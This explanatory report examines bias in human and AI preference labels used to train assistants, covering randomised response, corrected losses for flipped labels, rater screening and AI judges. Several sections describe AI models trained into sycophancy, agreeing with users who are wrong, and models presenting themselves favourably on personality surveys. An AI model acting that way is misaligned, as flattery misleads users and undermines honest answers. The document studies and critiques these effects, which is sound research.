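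The bias these methods address is often small. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, compared three decades of list experiments with direct questions and found that the bias was typically under 10 percentage points and about zero in some subject areas. Jann, Krumpal and Wolter (2019), in *Social Desirability Bias in Surveys*, call the evidence on how well randomised response and list experiments perform "mixed and often inconclusive".

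With enough answers, randomised response can be more accurate than a direct question despite its extra noise, even when the bias it removes is small. Suppose opinion is evenly divided, a direct question gives an estimate biased by b, and randomised response with p at 0.75 would remove that bias entirely. With n answers, the average squared error is 1/n for randomised response and b² + 0.25/n for the direct question, so randomised response is more accurate once n exceeds 0.75/b². That threshold is 75 answers for a bias of 10 percentage points and 1,875 for a bias of 2 points. Preference datasets contain far more labels than that.

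However, randomised response probably wouldn't remove the whole error. In the six studies with records, it cut wrong answers by about a fifth. If 100 raters are evenly split between a frank answer and a flattering one, but ten who prefer the frank answer choose the flattering one out of politeness, the flattering answer's reward-model score will be 0.41 higher when the two should be equal. If randomised response reduced those ten raters to eight, the gap would still be about 0.32.

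### Flipping labels and correcting the loss

For preference labels, software could replace the spinner. The rater labels the better answer, and the program reverses the label with probability 1 − p before it leaves the rater's computer. The developer knows p but not which labels the program reversed.

Training on these labels without a correction distorts the scores. With p at 0.75, a true split of 60 to 40 becomes 55 to 45, which cuts the gap between the two responses' scores from 0.41 to 0.20. A true split of 95 to 5 becomes 72.5 to 27.5, and the gap falls from 2.94 to 0.97. Strong preferences shrink more than weak ones. If nearly all raters reject a dangerous error and a small majority enjoys a compliment, uncorrected flips weaken the penalty for the error more than the reward for the compliment.

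A corrected loss fixes this. The ordinary loss is the penalty that reward-model training adds for each label. The corrected version is

[p × loss(label) − (1 − p) × loss(flipped label)]/(2p − 1)

where the flipped label is the opposite of the one the developer received. To see why this works, let L be the loss for the rater's real choice and M the loss for the opposite choice. With probability p, the developer receives the real choice and computes (pL − (1 − p)M)/(2p − 1). With probability 1 − p, the developer receives the opposite and computes (pM − (1 − p)L)/(2p − 1). The average is

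[p²L − p(1 − p)M + (1 − p)pM − (1 − p)²L]/(2p − 1)

The two terms in M cancel, leaving L × (p² − (1 − p)²)/(2p − 1). This equals L because p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1. So, on average, the developer trains on the loss from the unflipped labels.

For example, suppose answer A's score is 1 higher than answer B's. The ordinary loss is 0.31 for a label of A and 1.31 for a label of B. With p = 0.75, the corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. If a rater picked A, the loss is −0.19 three times in four and 1.81 one time in four, which averages 0.31, the ordinary loss for A.

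The correction works only for flips that are equally likely in both directions. Politeness mostly moves labels one way, so a developer can't remove its effect by treating it as random noise. In the example of the polite raters, the labels split 60 to 40 when the true preferences split 50 to 50. A developer who assumed that 10% of these labels were random mistakes would adjust the flattering answer's share to (0.60 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 62.5%, further from the true 50%. Randomised response can reduce courtesy bias only if it leads raters to choose differently.

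### The cost in training

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, designed a loss of this kind for reward models and tested it on synthetic data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, adapted it to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. They proved that the corrected loss is right on average and that the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about 1/(2p − 1)², the same factor as for an even split in Warner's method.

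The researchers tested it by training a small model, GPT-2 Large, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. A program that detects sentiment supplied 10,000 clean training labels, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. The same program scored the finished reviews.

| Average score of the reviews | Clean labels | 40% flipped, uncorrected | 40% flipped, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
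| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

In theory, this flip rate requires 25 times as many labels, yet the corrected DPO model performed no worse. The task was probably so easy that 10,000 noisy labels were still plenty.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test on about 161,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF. Its method adds noise to each training step instead of flipping labels beforehand, but in a single pass through the data it produces the same updates as the corrected loss on flipped labels. The table shows how often each model agreed with human labels it had not seen, where guessing would score 50%.

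| Model | No flips | 27% flips, uncorrected | 27% flips, corrected | 38% flips, uncorrected | 38% flips, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.8% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 58.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66.2% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 59.0% | 61.1% |

With 27% of labels flipped, the correction kept the loss to between 1.2 and 2.7 points. With 38% flipped, the loss was about 5 or 6 points. Most of these figures come from single training runs, and repeated runs varied by about a point. The correction mattered more for a larger model. At 38% flips, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 65.2% with the correction and 55.5% without it.

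A developer can't expect to do much better than randomised response by designing cleverer noise. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) reports that randomised response already reaches the theoretical minimum error for methods that hide each label before the developer receives it. Collecting more from each rater can help, however. In *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), software on the rater's side uses a full ranking of several answers but sends the developer only a noisy "good" or "bad" for each. Most of the errors fall on answers near the middle of the ranking, where a mistake matters least. Models trained this way beat models trained on uniformly flipped labels, although the rankings came from another AI model rather than people.

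No rater in any of these experiments knew about the flips. The researchers added the noise by computer to existing labels, so the results measure the harm done by the noise but not any gain in honesty from randomised response. Jiang and colleagues' accuracy figures also treat the human labels as correct. If politeness had shaped those labels, a model that reproduced the politeness would have scored higher.

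### Trust, repetition and quality checks

Randomised response makes people more candid only if they understand and trust it. Warner's respondents controlled the spinner, but a rater would have to trust the developer's own program to flip labels. Raters could instead roll a die and reverse their choice on a six, which would require only 2.25 times as many labels. But few people would keep this up for hundreds of comparisons, and if they stopped rolling, the developer would correct for flips that never happened and estimate a true 60% as 65%.

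Even a rater who trusts the program has some reason to misreport. With p at 0.75, a reviewer who initially thought both choices equally likely will be 75% sure of the rater's choice after seeing the label. In Stocké's terms, the method lowers the chance of being observed but doesn't eliminate it.

The protection also weakens as a rater gives more labels. Suppose one rater always prefers the flattering answer and another never does. Over 50 labels with p at 0.75, the first will have about 37 or 38 flattering marks and the second about 12 or 13, with a standard deviation of about 3. A reviewer could easily tell them apart. HH-RLHF's 115 crowdworkers gave an average of nearly 1,500 labels each.

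Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analysed what it takes to protect all of a person's labels together. Their scheme for randomised response would have to flip about 49.5% of a person's 50 labels to give the whole set the protection that one label has at p = 0.75. The developer would then need about 8,000 times as many labels as without flips.

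Their alternative averages the influence of each rater's labels during training and adds noise to the result. They tested it on a summarising task with 50 labels from each of 1,800 users. Under the stricter of two privacy settings, the trained models lost more often than they won against a model with no preference training. Under the looser setting, the method's win rate with one model rose from 39% to 63%, but an observer's odds about a person could shift by a factor of up to about 3,000. The company also still has to see the real labels.

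Flipped labels also make careless raters harder to catch. On test items with a known answer, a careful rater might be right 95% of the time and someone clicking at random 50%. After flips with p at 0.75, the careful rater's recorded score drops to 72.5%, while the random clicker's stays at 50%. To wrongly flag only about 5% of careful raters and miss only about 5% of random clickers, a vendor would need roughly 48 test items per rater instead of 7. The vendor could still check raters' speed, but could no longer ask them to explain their choices, as Community Alignment did, because the explanation would reveal the choice.

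If raters sincerely like flattery, the corrected loss recovers that preference too, and the assistant learns from it.

### Raters who want to steer the model

A rater may also misreport to influence the assistant rather than to gain approval. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, prove that standard training on labels from people with different views in effect combines those labels using a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each answer by how many votes it wins across all its comparisons with other answers. Raters can therefore sometimes get a result they prefer by lying.

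Suppose five raters compare a frank, a mild and a flattering answer in every possible pair. From best to worst, three raters rank them frank, mild, flattering, and two rank them mild, frank, flattering. If everyone votes honestly, the frank answer gets eight votes, the mild one seven and the flattering one none. Now suppose the two who favour the mild answer mark the flattering answer as better than the frank one, although they think it is worse and feel no need to be polite. The frank answer drops to six votes, the flattering one gains two, and the mild one comes first with seven.

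Neither anonymity nor randomised response removes this incentive. Anonymity also makes it harder to identify the raters who act on it. With randomised response, a strategic label still moves the corrected scores as much, on average, as an honest one. The risk depends on how much influence each rater has. The average rater supplied almost 1% of the labels in HH-RLHF but only about 0.03% in Community Alignment, where a lone rater would have had little to gain by lying.

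### Removing names instead

A cheaper way to protect raters is to remove their identities before anyone at the company sees the labels. This requires no extra labels, whereas randomised response with p at 0.75 would raise the cost of the labelling contract that Lambert describes from half a million dollars to about two million for the same precision.

| | Randomised response (p = 0.75) | Removing names |
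|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | About 4 times as many | No more than usual |
| Whom raters must trust | The program that flips the labels | Whoever holds the names until deletion |
| A rater's habits over many labels | Visible if the labels stay linked | Hidden if the links are deleted too |
| Test items | Much less informative | The vendor can score them before deleting names |

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan's results also support giving a trusted company the real labels. The extra error is inversely proportional to the number of labels if the company adds noise once during training, but only to the square root of that number if each rater's label is noisy from the start. With 100 times as many labels, the extra error falls to a hundredth in the first case and a tenth in the second.

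Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained a language model on regional average answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey. Although the survey's respondents are anonymous, someone with access to the model could often work out which region's answers it had learned from. Randomised response can limit such leaks, but only if it changes enough labels. At one of the looser privacy settings Qi and colleagues discuss, the method performed almost as well as training without protection, but they would expect it to flip fewer than one of their 1,500 labels.

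Individual labels can leak as well. Jiang and colleagues measured how much better an attacker could guess the preferred answer in pairs used for training than in new pairs, after allowing for what the model could predict before training. The advantage was 9.8 percentage points with ordinary DPO on HH-RLHF and close to zero with randomised labels. But a rater who worries about seeming harsh is probably thinking of the person who reviews the work, not of someone who might later analyse the finished model, and removing names addresses that worry directly.

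Randomised response still has the advantage that raters who control the chance device themselves don't have to believe a promise to delete their names. A developer could test whether this matters by having two groups label the same set of frank and flattering answers, one with names removed from the labels and the other using dice. With p at 0.75 and one label per person, about 980 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in how often they choose flattery. If the groups made similar choices, the developer would have little reason to pay for four times as many labels.

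## Whether screening raters or replacing them with AI removes the bias

Anonymity, better wording and randomised response are all meant to get more honest labels from the same raters. A developer could instead change who supplies the labels, by dropping raters who seem unreliable or by giving the work to an AI model.

A common sign of unreliability is answering the same question differently on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in two public datasets that use 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people scored an AI model's answers, and PluriHarms, in which they scored how harmful it would be to fulfil a request. The researchers used software to find similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

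By this measure, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) got conflicting scores, as did 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%). On three occasions, one PRISM rater scored the same assistant reply to "Hello", "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

The PRISM figure may be too low. When Ghafouri and colleagues applied the same similarity threshold to a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers considered one request more harmful than the other, so a careful rater might well score the two 15 points apart. In the other three pairs, where both requests meant the same thing, about 29% of raters gave scores more than 15 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding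 a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

### Four kinds of label

Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four categories, each with its own remedy. The last column shows how they classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave the same model's identical answer to the same request two scores at least 15 points apart.

| Category | What produced the label | Suggested remedy | Cases |
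|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Improve the question | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The task went wrong, for example through careless reading | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The rater had a real view, even if it was not fully settled | Train on it | 1 |

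Constructed preferences seem the most relevant to flattery. One rater scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A rater could similarly find a warm answer kind one day and fawning the next.

The sample is small, and the researchers had to infer what raters were thinking from the content of the exchange. They called a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't imagine anyone having a preference about it, which helps explain why all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk ended up in that category. The sample also contains only inconsistent scores, so it can't show how common genuine preferences are among labels in general.

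Comparisons may be more stable than scores, because someone in a bad mood might score every answer 20 points lower and still rank them in the same order. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many judgements between two concrete answers, especially when one is clearly better, probably reflect stable preferences.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are dropped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. They did not identify these raters by repeating questions. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

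inconsistency = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

A high ratio may mean that the rater scores carelessly. But a theme can include both mild and serious requests, and a rater who distinguishes between them will also give more varied scores.

The more consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, although the paper's abstract gives the full 13 as the effect of filtering. In simulated panels of five raters, the majority verdict changed on 17 requests when all five came from the more consistent half and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half, so some of the reversals may reflect close votes.

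The filter would remove many of the more permissive raters, whether or not their judgement was worse. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether the remaining labels would train a better reward model. They found that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a vendor couldn't avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting on those characteristics.

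### Consistent raters can still be biased

More fundamentally, consistency checks miss social desirability bias when it is consistent. A rater who is always polite passes them, as does one who sincerely likes flattery. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation with raters who consistently misread the question, for example by taking "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive.

Screening for consistency could even increase the bias. Suppose 20 of 100 raters always choose the flattering answer out of politeness, while the other 80 answer candidly and choose the frank one 70% of the time. The flattering answer gets 20 + 24 = 44 votes and loses. If a candid rater sees the same pair again, the two labels match only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so candid raters look unreliable. If the vendor drops half of the candid raters, the flattering answer wins with 32 of the remaining 60 votes,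 or 53%.

Repeating questions would be more useful if raters expected a different audience each time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, a 5% repeat rate adds $250 to a $5,000 job. A developer could collect the two labels in random order, one anonymously and the other after telling the rater that a named reviewer will read it. If raters chose flattering responses more often when they expected the reviewer to read their label, that would be evidence of misreporting. With 20 repeats per person, the margin of error for one rater's consistency would be about ±20 percentage points, so the test would be better for measuring the group's bias than for deciding which raters to drop. Raters might also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would hide some of the effect.

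### Why agreement between raters doesn't help

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a simple model to show how a bias that raters share survives averaging. Let p₀ be the probability that a rater would choose a given answer under normal conditions, f the fraction of labels that raters give under conditions that distort their judgement, and δ the change in probability that those conditions cause. The share of labels for that answer is then

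p = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

The number of raters doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift. If opinion is evenly split, 20% of labels are affected and δ is 0.15, the recorded share is 53%. This gives the favoured answer a lead of 0.12 in reward-model score. With β at 0.1, training would multiply its odds relative to the other answer by about 3.3.

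Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors, which leaves the developer with less independent information than the number of raters suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction from survey sampling:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of raters, n is the number in each group that shares conditions, and ρ measures how similar their answers are within a group. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and ρ at 0.1, the effective number is only about 48. The standard error of an even split rises from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The correlation doesn't change the average shift of 3 points, but it makes a shift of that size much harder to detect.

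A shared bias can also make the labels look better to a vendor that judges quality by how often raters agree. If candid raters would split evenly between two answers, any two of them would agree half the time. If politeness moves the split to 80 to 20, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk proposed stress as the cause, and the algebra is the same for politeness. But they measured no effect, and all the values of f, δ and ρ above are illustrative. Their suggestion to look for sudden changes in labels after a vendor changes its policy would also work well for politeness. If raters began choosing less flattering answers in the week a vendor started reviewing their explanations, the reviews would be a plausible cause, provided the requests and answers hadn't changed too.

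### Desirability scales as a filter

A developer could try to use a questionnaire to identify raters who adjust their answers to look good. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) lists three common scales: Edwards's, Crowne and Marlowe's, and the newer Social Desirability Scale-17. The developer would give one of these to applicants and reject those who claimed too many virtues.

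There is some reason to expect screening out high scorers to work, since they were easier to influence in both Crowne's and Stocké's research. But Stocké's respondents shifted toward whatever they thought others approved of. A vendor that rejected high scorers would lose both people who mark the frank answer to look rigorous and people who mark the flattering one to seem kind, so sycophancy could increase or decrease.

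A high score on a desirability scale can also reflect honest answers. Someone who claims to be always willing to admit a mistake may really be unusually willing to do so, which would be a good quality in a rater. In 1983, the psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's descriptions of themselves with their spouses' descriptions of them. Correcting the self-descriptions for desirability scores mostly made the two agree less, which suggests that the scales partly measure real traits and that the correction removed accurate information.

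Even a moderately accurate scale would exclude many candid people. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants shade their labels to look good, and a scale flags 60% of them and 30% of the other 80. Rejecting everyone it flags would exclude 12 people who shade their labels and 24 who don't. The share who shade their labels would fall from 20% to 12.5%, but more than a third of the applicants would be rejected. Applicants who want the job could also learn to admit a few small faults, and the scale would then favour the people best at managing impressions.

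The scales seem more useful for analysis than for hiring. A developer could vary who can see the labels and then check, as Stocké did, whether high scorers change their choices more than low scorers. That would help explain any effect of privacy without excluding anyone for claiming to be honest.

### AI judges and the rules they follow

The ordinary reasons for misreporting, such as fear of losing a job or offending a colleague, don't apply to an AI judge. But someone has to tell it what to reward, and the training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta shows how those instructions can favour agreement even when nobody asks for flattery.

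The researchers began with 3,602 values from a catalogue based on 308,210 real conversations between people and AI, and deliberately searched for those most likely to encourage sycophancy. Claude 4 Sonnet first rated how likely each value was to do so if a judge gave it too much weight. It rated 2,072 as at least a moderate risk, and the researchers kept the 200 that best combined high risk with frequent use. For each of these, Claude then compared 20 pairs of answers, each with one sycophantic and one appropriate answer, and predicted which one a judge who strongly prioritised the value would prefer. The researchers chose 20 of the 50 values most strongly linked to sycophancy, covering different themes, including empathy, courtesy and supportiveness.

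Claude Opus wrote the scoring rules, or rubrics, for each value. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, yet its rubric for social harmony required the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a paired rubric that prioritised its opposite, such as honest criticism for supportiveness.

The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model, one for each rubric. Each copy wrote eight answers to each request, another AI model scored them from 1 to 5, and training made answers that scored above the average for the eight more likely. The table shows how often the trained models agreed with users when they shouldn't have.

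| Rubric | Inappropriate agreement after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasised the opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between the paired rubrics was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points. The average gap widened from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and might have kept growing with more training.

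These figures can't be used to estimate how much sycophancy AI judges cause in commercial training, because the researchers chose the values to produce an effect. Some of the rubrics were also close to instructions to be sycophantic. The user compliance rubric, for example, rewarded answers that never disagreed with the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement, such as the one for "self-expression", while others reduced it, such as the one for "realistic expectations".

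The experiment doesn't show whether AI judges reward flattery more or less than people do. It does suggest that AI judges are easier to inspect and correct, because a developer can read a rubric and delete a bad instruction but has no comparable way to examine a human rater's habits of politeness.

The choice of AI judge also matters. In their audit of human preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three AI models check the same 28,402 answers for inappropriate agreement, using identical instructions. One flagged 42.1% of them, another 32.2% and the third 30.6%. A developer who replaced raters with one of these models would adopt that model's threshold for inappropriate agreement.

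Some sycophancy also arises after training, so changing the rater can't prevent it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

### Language models that describe themselves favourably

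AI models can also show something like social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. Each batch began a new session, so the model couldn't see its earlier answers. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a five-point scale.

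| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

Every score moved toward the end that people consider more desirable. The average change was very large, at 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. From just five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey changed its answers about as much as asking five questions together.

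Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, explains at most some of the shift. When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, so that agreeing meant claiming the less desirable trait, the shift fell from about 1.2 standard deviations to 0.54. Rephrasing the questions and changing their order made little difference. The answers also passed standard tests of internal consistency, so these tests would not expose the bias in either a model or a consistently polite rater.

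The models may not have been misreporting anything. Most of GPT-4's answers to single questions were near the middle of the scale, perhaps only because an isolated question gave it little reason to describe itself in any particular way. A longer questionnaire may have prompted it to describe the assistant its developers had trained it to be, which really is agreeable and conscientious. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* raises the same difficulty because it asked models whether statements from desirability scales were true of them, and a chatbot that claims never to have intensely disliked anyone is probably right.

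*The Personality Trap* (2026) notes that several researchers reject self-report personality tests for language models altogether, though others consider them valid. The models Salecha and colleagues tested are also old, but newer ones still describe themselves favourably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness, compared with 3.55 for people, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04 for people. That study did not test whether GPT-5 changes its answers when it recognises a personality test.

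Two of the researchers said in an interview, published as Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), that they suspected the behaviour came from the training data and human feedback, but they hadn't tested this. If human feedback is partly responsible, an AI judge trained on human labels could pass the raters' biases on to the next model, and replacing the raters would then only make the source of the bias harder to see.

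### Survey corrections tried on simulated people

Some researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, and have tried to correct the models' answers with techniques designed for people. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) gave three models 5,441 invented profiles with details such as age, race and party. The models answered ten questions from a 2020 US election survey as these people might. On average, all three leaned further toward the socially desirable answer than the real respondents had.

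The researchers then changed the prompts. In one version they asked what "this respondent" would think, and in a fuller rewrite they also made some of the questions more neutral. In other versions they reversed the question, told the model to reason logically, or asked for sincerity and promised not to judge. The table shows how much each version changed the average gap between simulated and real answers. The largest possible gap is 1, and a minus sign means the gap shrank. An asterisk marks changes whose 95% interval across questions excluded zero.

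| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Third person and neutral wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to reason logically | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Promise not to judge | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

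Third-person wording alone was the most reliable correction, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap in the two models it helped. The promise not to judge made GPT-4.1-mini's answers more socially desirable. Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity may have made the situation seem more like an evaluation, though they didn't test this. Reassurance can also backfire with people by making a question seem more sensitive, but the cause may be different.

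The comparison treats the real respondents' answers as correct, but some of those answers may have been chosen because they were socially desirable. A model that matched them perfectly would reproduce that bias. On all nine questions that had a desirable answer, it was also the more left-leaning one, so some of the gap may reflect political bias in the models.

None of this shows how wording affects an AI judge's choice between a frank answer and a flattering one, so a promise not to judge may do harm even when the judge is software. A developer could test this by giving the judge the same pairs of answers under each wording, including pairs in which the user is wrong and the correct answer is known.

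Simulated raters may also be a poor substitute for a varied group of people. In Chapala and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1-mini, only political ideology and party made the simulated groups differ from one another in substantially the same way as the real ones. Age, race, gender and church attendance did little to reproduce those differences. A developer who replaced raters from many backgrounds with simulated ones could therefore get labels that appear to reflect many backgrounds but mostly repeat the same model's preferences.
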